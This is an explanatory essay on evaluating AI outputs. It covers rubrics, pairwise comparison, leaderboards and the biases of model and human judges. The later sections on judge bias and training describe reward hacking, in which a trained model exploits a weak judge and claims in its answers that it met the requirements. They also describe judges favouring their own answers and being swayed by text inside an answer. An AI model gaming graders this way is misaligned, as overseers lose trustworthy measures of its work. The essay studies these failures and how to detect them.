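The two graders agree on one reply out of five. If the rubric asks only whether the reply is urgent enough, and both graders count level 2 and above as a yes, they agree on all five. Neither has changed their mind. The new verdicts no longer record the differences they disagreed about, including real ones, such as the difference between a reply that is just urgent enough and one that is very clear. Choi and colleagues measured the benefit of keeping more levels, and found that scales with five or seven gave less noisy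 results. Losing the finer distinctions is harmless if the rubric only has to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, but a rubric meant to find the best of several good replies needs them.

Yes-or-no items can also be unclear. One economics task in the German assessment asked for arguments about nudging people to save energy, and the raters had to say whether each answer reached a clear conclusion. Their alpha was 0.035, almost no agreement beyond chance. They were unanimous on 29% of the answers, whereas three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. In training, these raters had done a trial rating and discussed the results.

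On the same task, alpha for the total score was 0.65. Across the four economics tasks it ranged from 0.58 to 0.71, and in each task it was at least as high as the alpha for any single criterion in the total. So the raters roughly agreed on an answer's overall quality but often disagreed on how well it met individual criteria.

This happens because the total is an average of the criteria, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If one rater accepts the conclusion and rejects the economic argument, and another does the reverse, they give the same total. That may be good enough for ranking students, but a student deciding whether to work on conclusions or arguments would get different advice from the two raters.

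Baumartz and colleagues also tried replacing one rater with a model. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement within the group stayed the same or rose on 91 of 103 measures, most of them single criteria. This is less impressive because the researchers chose the best of roughly fifty or more combinations using these same results. Also, where people hardly agree with one another, a model can easily replace one of them without lowering agreement.

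### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics take a long time to write, so developers would like models to write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. For each question, two annotators independently wrote a rubric of yes-or-no items without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two. Model judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one. The table shows how often four of the judges were right.

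| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in this comparison scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with the generated one. Generating more rubrics or revising them over several rounds didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with two randomly chosen human criteria, but stayed below 60% with its own complete rubrics.

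The generated rubrics left out much of what people thought essential, containing between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. One user asked for Java code that would translate queries from one kind of database to another in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this and say which cases it covered. The generated rubric required full coverage and particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. As a result, the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that claimed to handle everything.

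The gap would probably be a different size on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was much longer or better formatted. That is why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The researchers also call generated criteria hallucinations if they match no human criterion, but such criteria could be sensible. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because they show that the judges' own criteria led them to the wrong response.

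There are some reasons to think models could do better. Nagl points out that in the comparisons where generated rubrics fell short, the models had no reference solution. Patel and colleagues did give the model an instructor's solution for each business case, and had three people write rubrics for some of the questions as a check. In essay scoring, rubrics that a model revised using human-scored essays worked as well as detailed human ones. But letting a model elaborate on human-written rubrics lowered agreement. For now, it seems reasonable to have a model write the first draft as long as an expert decides which criteria to keep.

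Judges can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. With the human rubrics, they chose the wrong response in at least about 15% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for part of a computer program. The judge marked one response as lacking this but still chose it because its explanation was better.

### Does a rubric turn opinion into fact?

If a rubric's criteria are clear and its weights are fixed, the total follows by arithmetic, so the score is a fact relative to the rubric. But choosing the criteria and weights still takes judgement. The rubric's author makes that judgement in advance for every reply, whereas a grader without a rubric makes it while reading. Deciding in advance makes grading more consistent, but a bad decision affects every score.

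A rubric's author can't foresee everything, either. Karp and colleagues (2025) used a model to grade three AI-written judgments for the practical part of an examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. The model had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and according to Nagl it gave the judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them between 8 and 37 and failed all three because of fundamental legal errors.

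Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens, but the gap is too large to be explained by ordinary severity. Since the committee had the same criteria, it either noticed failings that the judge overlooked or took off points for errors that the criteria didn't cover. Nagl recommends that examiners decide in advance which errors are enough on their own to fail an answer, as the negative criterion in the warfarin rubric was meant to do. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have changed the judge's scores in the Polish case, and a grader would still have to recognize the error.

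Nagl defends rubrics on the grounds that other people can check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. This defence doesn't depend on turning opinions into facts. Someone who receives a 6 out of 10 with no explanation can only ask for a second opinion. With a rubric, the developer of the model that wrote reply A can object that two points for a phone call is too few, or that the grader overlooked a sentence. We know that the judge in RubricBench ignored a requirement only because it was written down and the judge had commented on it.

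This argument is strong when a grade has consequences for somebody and that person can see the weights and the verdict on each criterion as well as the total. It is weaker for qualities such as persuasiveness, which may be impossible to list in advance. Nagl would let graders award a small part of the points, perhaps a tenth, for overall quality if they give a written reason. A score that is open to challenge can still be inaccurate. In JudgmentBench, practising attorneys who compared legal answers in pairs put them in the intended order far more reliably than attorneys who scored them with rubrics.

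## Comparing two outputs instead of scoring one

Comparison's advantage over rubrics in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits an idea in psychology that the paper traces to L. L. Thurstone. He observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one on its own. For example, most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier, but few could give the weight of either in kilograms.

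Comparing two answers helps partly because it cancels out a grader's severity. A grader who takes a point off every answer will still prefer the better one. But comparison doesn't cancel out her reaction to a particular answer. If she likes the weaker answer's style enough to overrate it by more than the difference in quality, she will choose it.

### From comparisons to a ranking

The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a strength, θ, and says that the probability of A beating B is:

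P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

Suppose 20 graders compare two replies and 15 prefer A. The odds in favor of A are 3 to 1, so the gap between the two strengths is ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the gap matters, so by convention the strengths add up to zero, which gives A 0.55 and B −0.55. With these strengths, the formula gives e^0.55 / (e^0.55 + e^−0.55) = 1.73 / (1.73 + 0.58), or 75%, matching the share of graders who preferred A.

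With more than two outputs, a program calculates the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It doesn't need a result for every pair, because under this model the odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats a third reply, C, by 2 to 1, the model predicts that A would beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

### Thirty legal tasks graded both ways

Yang and colleagues wanted to know which method ranks answers closer to their real order of quality. Using either method to define that order would have favoured that method, so they tried to create answers whose order was known in advance. They took 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle, such as analysing a deposition or drafting a checklist for a share purchase, and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt listed six qualities, including analytical depth, precision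 and nuance, and asked for all six at the same level. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded the answers. On one task, a lawyer would score three answers, one from each level, using a rubric. On the next, the same lawyer would compare three answers in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
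|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the second row, the researchers converted each lawyer's rubric scores into pairwise comparisons and counted a tie as half right. The rank correlation in the first row uses the pooled verdicts of all the lawyers who graded a task. With three levels, the correlation is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places and −1 for the reverse order, and random orders average 0. So the pooled comparisons usually gave the intended order or something close to it, while the pooled rubric scores did only a little better than chance.

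Single comparisons were much less accurate, with about a third going against the intended order. Pooling explains the difference, since each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If 17 lawyers vote independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The actual result was close to this. The pooled comparisons put the higher level first in 91% of cases on average across the three pairs of levels, compared with 57% for the rubric scores.

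Adding more rubric graders might not have helped. Averaging over more people reduces the effect of individual differences between graders, but if people using the rubric tend to score all three levels about equally, the order stays close to random.

We can therefore infer little about any individual lawyer from the 0.908. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different versions. If each lawyer had independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have agreed about 56% of the time, so their choices seem to have had little in common beyond a modest leaning towards the higher level. That leaning is enough to rank three levels with 17 lawyers, but not to make one lawyer's choice between two drafts reliable.

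### Length and the intended order

The intended order comes from the prompt, and the answers may not have matched it exactly. The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo might be deep but imprecise. When the researchers set the qualities at different levels within an answer, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons than with rubrics, by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers graded these answers.

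Length is a more serious problem. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one, so always choosing the longer answer would have been more accurate than any of the lawyers. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. When twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 of their comparisons, the share in which they chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

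The researchers split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

- before the change, 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703;
- after it, 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over a coin toss was associated with length, and if both answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. This assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because longer legal answers, including the rewritten ones, may contain more useful analysis.

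Still, 57% is not far above the 54% that the rubric scores achieved, so much of comparison's lead in single judgements may depend on length. The gap between the two figures can't show how much, because they come from different sets of pairs and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to measuring the differences between the levels. Legal experts wrote them and other experts reviewed them, but Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might have done better. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they got the same score about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria were about completeness, and answers can cover the same points in very different depth.

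The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice benefited least from comparing, matching the intended order in 56% of comparisons and 51% of rubric judgements. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparison may capture qualities that experienced lawyers recognize but can't easily list. If that were the main reason, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most, so the result fits better with the simpler explanation that comparing is easier. Seven people are too few to settle which explanation is right.

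### School essays

Education researchers call this method comparative judgement and have tried it on school essays and other complex work. Yang and colleagues report that studies have found it can be more reliable than rubric grading, and that novices using it can be about as consistent as experienced graders. Mathematics education researchers have checked its results against conventional exam marks.

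The same literature gives reasons for caution. Graders with rubrics can also agree closely, and readers who agree may all be responding to something only loosely related to quality, such as an essay's length.

Comparison also saves less time than the legal study suggests when there are many essays. At the median times in JudgmentBench, scoring 30 answers with a rubric would take about 2.4 hours, while comparing all 435 pairs would take about 14 hours. With the Bradley–Terry model, a school can compare only some of the pairs, but this saves time only if each essay appears in no more than about five of them. Even five is optimistic, because the lawyers saw each answer in two comparisons and had already read it by the second.

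### Comparisons by professionals in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses comparison to grade work on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, people from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first study, beating or tying the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

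Hiding the source of the work only partly worked, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, and The Decoder (2025) notes that neat formatting can win points even when the content is no better. On plain text, that advantage disappeared and the models did far worse than the human experts.

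Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader could score at least 50% by calling every pair a tie without looking at the outputs. The five-point gap is therefore larger than it sounds, because the model's margin above 50% is about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

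The model grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues kept the same agreement figures in the version of the paper they presented at a 2026 conference, and still recommended human experts.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later used model judges on the same tasks, and its three small commercial models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. This doesn't show that they judge better than the experts, because the study treats ties differently from GDPval and any shared preference for tidy formatting would make the models agree more often.

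### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes. GDPval-AA, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has models do the GDPval tasks and ranks them by model judges' verdicts. The company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reports the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

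A small lead on such a leaderboard barely predicts which model will do better on any single task. In an early version of GDPval-AA, GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points and Claude Opus 4.5 was second with 1,399, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By the Elo formula, a 29-point lead means GPT-5.2 would win about 54% of comparisons between the two.

An overall ranking can also hide serious weaknesses. Suppose 90% of the questions on a leaderboard are casual and 10% are medical. A model that beats another in 60% of the casual comparisons but only 10% of the medical ones wins 55% overall and ranks higher. A hospital that chose between the two by that ranking would get the one that is worse at medical questions.

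Style affects the votes as well. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites research showing that model judges in pairwise comparisons favor longer answers unless someone corrects for length, and that the order of the two answers can change the verdict. People respond to surface features too. Yang and colleagues predicted the lawyers' preferences from features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings, scoring 0.67 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A high leaderboard rank is evidence that voters like a model's answers, but it can't show how much they are responding to style.

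### Pass marks, reasons and cycles

Comparison alone sets no pass mark, since the best of ten dangerous replies still comes first. Graders can set one by adding an output of known quality to the set. *GDPval-AA v2*, a page on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, reports that the June 2026 version of the leaderboard placed the human experts' work at about 1,000 points. On that scale, a model with 1,200 points should beat an expert's work about 76% of the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. This gives the scale a stable reference point but doesn't establish which rating is good enough.

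For the warfarin question, a clinician could write a barely safe reply and fail any other reply that usually loses to it in comparisons. Someone still has to decide what "barely safe" means, and graders might prefer a charming but dangerous reply to the clinician's.

Comparison also gives no reasons unless somebody asks for them. Nagl rates it poorly on reasons, feedback to students and the examiner's control over the mark, and would keep rubrics as the default for legal exams despite the results of JudgmentBench. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and the number of readers who preferred another script would hardly qualify as one. The experts in GDPval did explain their choices, and the researchers found from these explanations that models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Such explanations are useful to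 a developer but less so to an individual candidate, because the votes behind a rank may have conflicting reasons. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform the comparison, and GDPval's model grader already receives one along with the two pieces of work.

Finally, preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose three graders rank three replies to the warfarin patient:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
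|---|---|---|---|
| Grader who values safety | A | B | C |
| Grader who values clarity | B | C | A |
| Grader who values kindness | C | A | B |

Suppose three graders compare replies A, B and C in pairs. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No ranking fits all three results, even though no grader has made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model would give the replies equal strength and predict an even split for each pair, although every pair split two to one. A single grader can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by paying attention to a different quality in each comparison. Publishing the results for each pair lets readers check whether the model's predictions match them.

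### The claim a preference ranking makes

Ranking A above B by votes implies that similar graders, given similar outputs, will usually prefer A to B, not just that these graders did. Anyone can test this prediction with new graders, and it can be true even if a large minority disagrees.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts choose between two research reports on each of more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts voted on each pair. The researchers had kept only good reports, so many of the choices were probably close. But the dataset labels the majority's choice as the preferred report regardless of the margin, so a ranking based on those labels would treat a two-to-one vote like a unanimous one.

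The prediction also depends on which outputs the graders saw. In JudgmentBench, the lawyers preferred the excellent answers when those were longer, but not when the weaker answers were longer. A researcher who claims that the preferred answer is also the better one needs evidence of quality besides the votes.

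## Reliable verdicts that are wrong

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers and always picks the one on the left without reading either. If she grades the same pairs next week, she will give the same 100 verdicts. But if the better answer is on the left in half of the pairs, she is right 50 times out of 100, no better than a coin toss.

Her verdicts are perfectly repeatable, but they have no validity, because they don't reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Her habit of choosing the left is a systematic bias, an error that pushes verdicts the same way each time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

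score = true quality + bias + noise

Repeating the grading reduces only the noise. If a judge gives every long answer one point too many, the average of 100 runs will still be one point too high.

Verdicts also lack validity when a score measures something other than what its name suggests. The judge that Han and colleagues tested on teacher interviews came closest to the human ratings on coherence, but its faithfulness and correctness scores often differed from them when a speaker's meaning wasn't literal. A good interpretation of a hint goes beyond the speaker's words, so a judge that looks for support in those words may give it a low score.

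### Twenty-one judges and the order of the answers

Norman and colleagues tested model judges for this combination of repeatability and bias. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench and RewardBench contain pairs in which people preferred one answer, while JudgeBench has 350 items where one answer is objectively correct. The researchers measured how often judges agreed with the reference verdicts, how often they gave the same verdict again, and how swapping the order of the two answers affected their verdicts.

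The table shows six of the judges. The figures for repeatability (Krippendorff's alpha between runs) and position bias come from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
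| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the strongest position bias. Anyone who chose a judge by repeatability alone would have picked it over Claude Opus 4.6.

Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in first position. By that definition, Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.192 means it chose one position about 69% of the time, which doesn't fit its other figures. When a verdict changes with the order of the answers, the judge has chosen the same position twice, and in all other pairs it has chosen each position once. If 18.9% of verdicts change and there are no ties, one position can win at most 59.5% of comparisons.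 The 0.192 may instead be the gap between the two positions' shares, roughly 60% against 40%, or ties may have affected the calculation.

A judge can also have a low position bias score even when many of its verdicts change with the order of the answers. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but 18.1% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they nearly cancelled out in the score. Some of the changes were probably random, because MiniMax M2.7 was also the least repeatable judge.

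Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 25% to 50% of verdicts changed with the order of the answers. In their own tests, the average was about 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The problem has shrunk, but not steadily, since GPT-5.4 had a stronger position bias than GPT-4o, which is two years older. The jump for Llama 3.3 70B on JudgeBench suggests that order matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is right.

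A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close (0.38 to 0.51) that tiny differences changed the order. Another is that picking the answer people like is a different task from picking the correct one, which is what JudgeBench tests. Someone who needs a judge to check medical facts would therefore learn more from JudgeBench.

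These results come from judges that answered with little or no reasoning. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in most models that have it, and capped it at a very short length for the two Gemini Pro models. With more reasoning, the same judges might have been more or less biased.

### Length

A judge may prefer longer answers because they look thorough. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for every judge. They tested only one set of instructions for pairwise comparison and warn against assuming that the bias is absent in other settings. A correlation this close to zero is slightly odd, since even a fair judge would probably favour longer answers a little.

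Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a much stronger association. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. The analysis controlled for which model wrote the answer, so this isn't just because better models write more. But a model's longer answers may also be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria, so the rise may partly reflect real differences in quality rather than bias. Length bias may well have shrunk on MT-Bench, but a hospital can't infer from that whether it can ignore length when a judge ranks medical answers.

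### A model's own answers

The same eight models also favoured their own answers, even though they weren't told who had written each one and the order was random. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. This measure controls for the answer's quality, because all the judges ranked the same text.

The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of only 0.97, but the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0, so its gap could not have exceeded about 1.0. Its smaller gap is therefore not evidence that it was more impartial.

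Scores can give a different impression from ranks. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did. Yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, presumably because it scored those even more harshly.

Self-preference may arise because a model finds its own writing style familiar, or because it writes and judges with the same idea of what a good answer contains. The model may also make the same mistake in both roles. If it wrongly believes that a drug is safe, it will say so when it answers and agree when it judges.

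Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of a judge's apparent self-preference comes from questions it finds too hard. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge still chose the poor answer just as often, self-preference couldn't be the reason. On one reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own poor answers by 23 percentage points on a set of general questions. The researchers attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, though their abstract explains that figure differently. Most of the judges were also small or old models.

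Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, and the same models scored the selections without labels showing which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The result suggests that self-preference depends at least partly on the written text.

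Chae and colleagues found that labelling a selection "your own selection" raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with labelling it as another model's. It made no difference whether the label was true. Ansari and colleagues, however, found that showing the models' names reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The results may differ because a model may not know its own product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous.

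Some tests find no favouritism. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges of a coaching program for dental hygiene students, and none met their criterion for favouring its own model family. Nobody has used the same method on both old and new judges, so it is unclear whether self-preference is shrinking. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their review by physicians, so we know that a judge and other models give different verdicts on the judge's own answers, but not whose verdicts are closer to a doctor's.

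### Confident answers and problems the judge can't solve

A grader who can't check a claim may treat a confident tone as a sign that it is true. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training earned points by claiming that its answers met the requirements. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote the passage that met each criterion, it gave the same answers lower scores. More generally, text inside an answer can influence the model that grades it.

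People may be vulnerable too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that after the Polish legal exam in which a model judge gave high marks to failing judgments, the examiners worried that "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Neither study compared confident and hesitant versions of the same answer, so neither shows how large the effect is in current models.

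*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) provides better evidence about problems that a judge can't solve itself. In the study, a judge compared answers that a smaller model had written with and without a user's feedback. The judge preferred the version with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have improved its own answer without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it would have needed the feedback.

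A more expensive judge isn't always safer. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a programming task about time intervals that touch. A frontier model solved it in only one of three attempts, and as a judge it praised a solution with the same kind of bug as its own failed attempts. A smaller model solved the task all three times and avoided the mistake. Three attempts per task are too few to measure how often this happens, but the example suggests having a model try some of the problems before using it as a judge.

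Judges have improved greatly on problems of moderate difficulty. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o chose the correct verdict 66.7% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Judges still make mistakes on harder problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) asked judges to find science solutions that reach the right result by a shortcut, such as narrowing down a number by trial when the problem was meant to test analysis. Each step can be correct in such a solution. The judges missed shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability, so most of their errors were missed shortcuts rather than false alarms.

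### Biases in human graders

People have systematic biases as well, and length seems to have influenced the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

Another human bias is the halo effect, in which one good feature raises the marks for unrelated ones. A grader who admires the clear layout of a medical reply may also give it a higher mark for accuracy. Researchers can test for this by giving one group of graders a text in a neat layout and another group the same text in a messy layout, then comparing their marks for accuracy. High marks for both layout and accuracy don't prove a halo effect, because careful writers may be good at both.

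Seeing an earlier grade can also influence the next grader. Suppose the first grader gives an essay 4 out of 10, and the second would have given it 8. If the second grader sees the 4 and moves halfway towards it, she gives a 6. The gap falls from four points to two, so their agreement looks better, although she has learned nothing new about the essay.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment on expectations. In it, 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Each person first saw a page introducing the model. For a third of them, the page described a more capable model than the one they would use, and for another third, a less capable one.

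Before starting, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people who expected a better model were, on average, using weaker models than the other group. If experience alone had determined the ratings, their ratings should have ended up lower.

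What people had been led to expect had no measurable effect on the quality of their finished work, and that quality did not predict how their impression of the model changed. The change was associated with whether they felt the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. Some association is unsurprising because all three were self-reported.

Morabito and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards may measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. Their participants saw a name and a description and then rated the model as a whole, while visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on two anonymous answers. The finding applies more directly to customer surveys and to staff ratings of a new system collected after the company has announced how good it is.

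### Training on the verdicts

A model trained on a grader's verdicts can learn to exploit the grader's biases, as with the soothing replies to the warfarin patient. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is older than rubric-based training. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which training a model too long on one reward model lowered its score from a better reward model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in rubric-based grading. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. The judge that decided which rubric criteria each answer met was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models graded the answers separately, and their verdicts were not used in training.

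With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the score from the three frontier models levelled off. When GPT-4o-mini newly marked a criterion as met, the three frontier models unanimously rejected that verdict 39% of the time early in the medical training and 65% of the time by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rise to 65% could have happened even if the model wasn't cheating more. Once a model has learned the easy criteria, fewer real improvements remain, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But on HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving and reached 0.316.

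In most of the wrong credits, the judges accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred something that the answer never stated, or settled for a related topic. On the warfarin rubric, for instance, a judge might credit "speak to your doctor" even though the criterion requires the patient to do so before taking any tablets.

A stronger judge couldn't compensate for a poor rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when they judged overall quality without it. After training, the answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, relevant and concise. All these comparisons rely on model judges, including the three frontier models, so the judges may share the kind of errors described in the section on reliability.

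Developers can watch for reward hacking by regularly grading the answers with a second judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why this works even if the second judge is imperfect. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make the two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

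### Remedies and their limits

**Swapped order.** The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict counts only if the same answer wins both times. The grader who always picks the left would produce 100 ties. This removes her position bias but doesn't show which answers are better, because she never compared them. It also doubles the number of judgements and doesn't correct for bias toward length or style, which are the same in both orders.

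Removing authors' names from answers is worthwhile, because labels alone changed the scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. But the judges in the medical study ranked their own answers higher without seeing any names. Using judges that wrote none of the answers avoids this direct self-preference, though they may still favour a related model that writes in a similar way.

**Reference answers and sources.** A judge can check an answer better when it has a reference answer or the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for errors with or without the source. On one collection of datasets, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (guessing gives 0.5), while the worst judge with it reached 0.775. However, a reference can be wrong or lead the judge to reject a good answer that takes another approach. Having the judge write its own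 reference first is risky for problems it can't solve. In the small programming study, this backfired on the one task that neither judge could solve.

**Planted errors.** Someone inserts known mistakes into good answers and counts how many the judge finds. This measures how many bad answers get through, which agreement figures may hide. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a company's study of a judge that monitored a live customer-service system, shows why such a test is needed. The judge caught well under a quarter of a set of recurring problems that people had confirmed, and it did worse when a problem spread over several turns of a conversation. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalization. Planted errors have the same weakness as that rubric, because they test only for mistakes that somebody thought of.

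Known error rates can also correct an overall result, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops. If a judge passes a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, and passes a share p of all answers, then the true share of good answers is:

(p − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones and 72% of all answers. The formula gives (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70, so 70% of the answers are good, but we can't tell from this which ones.

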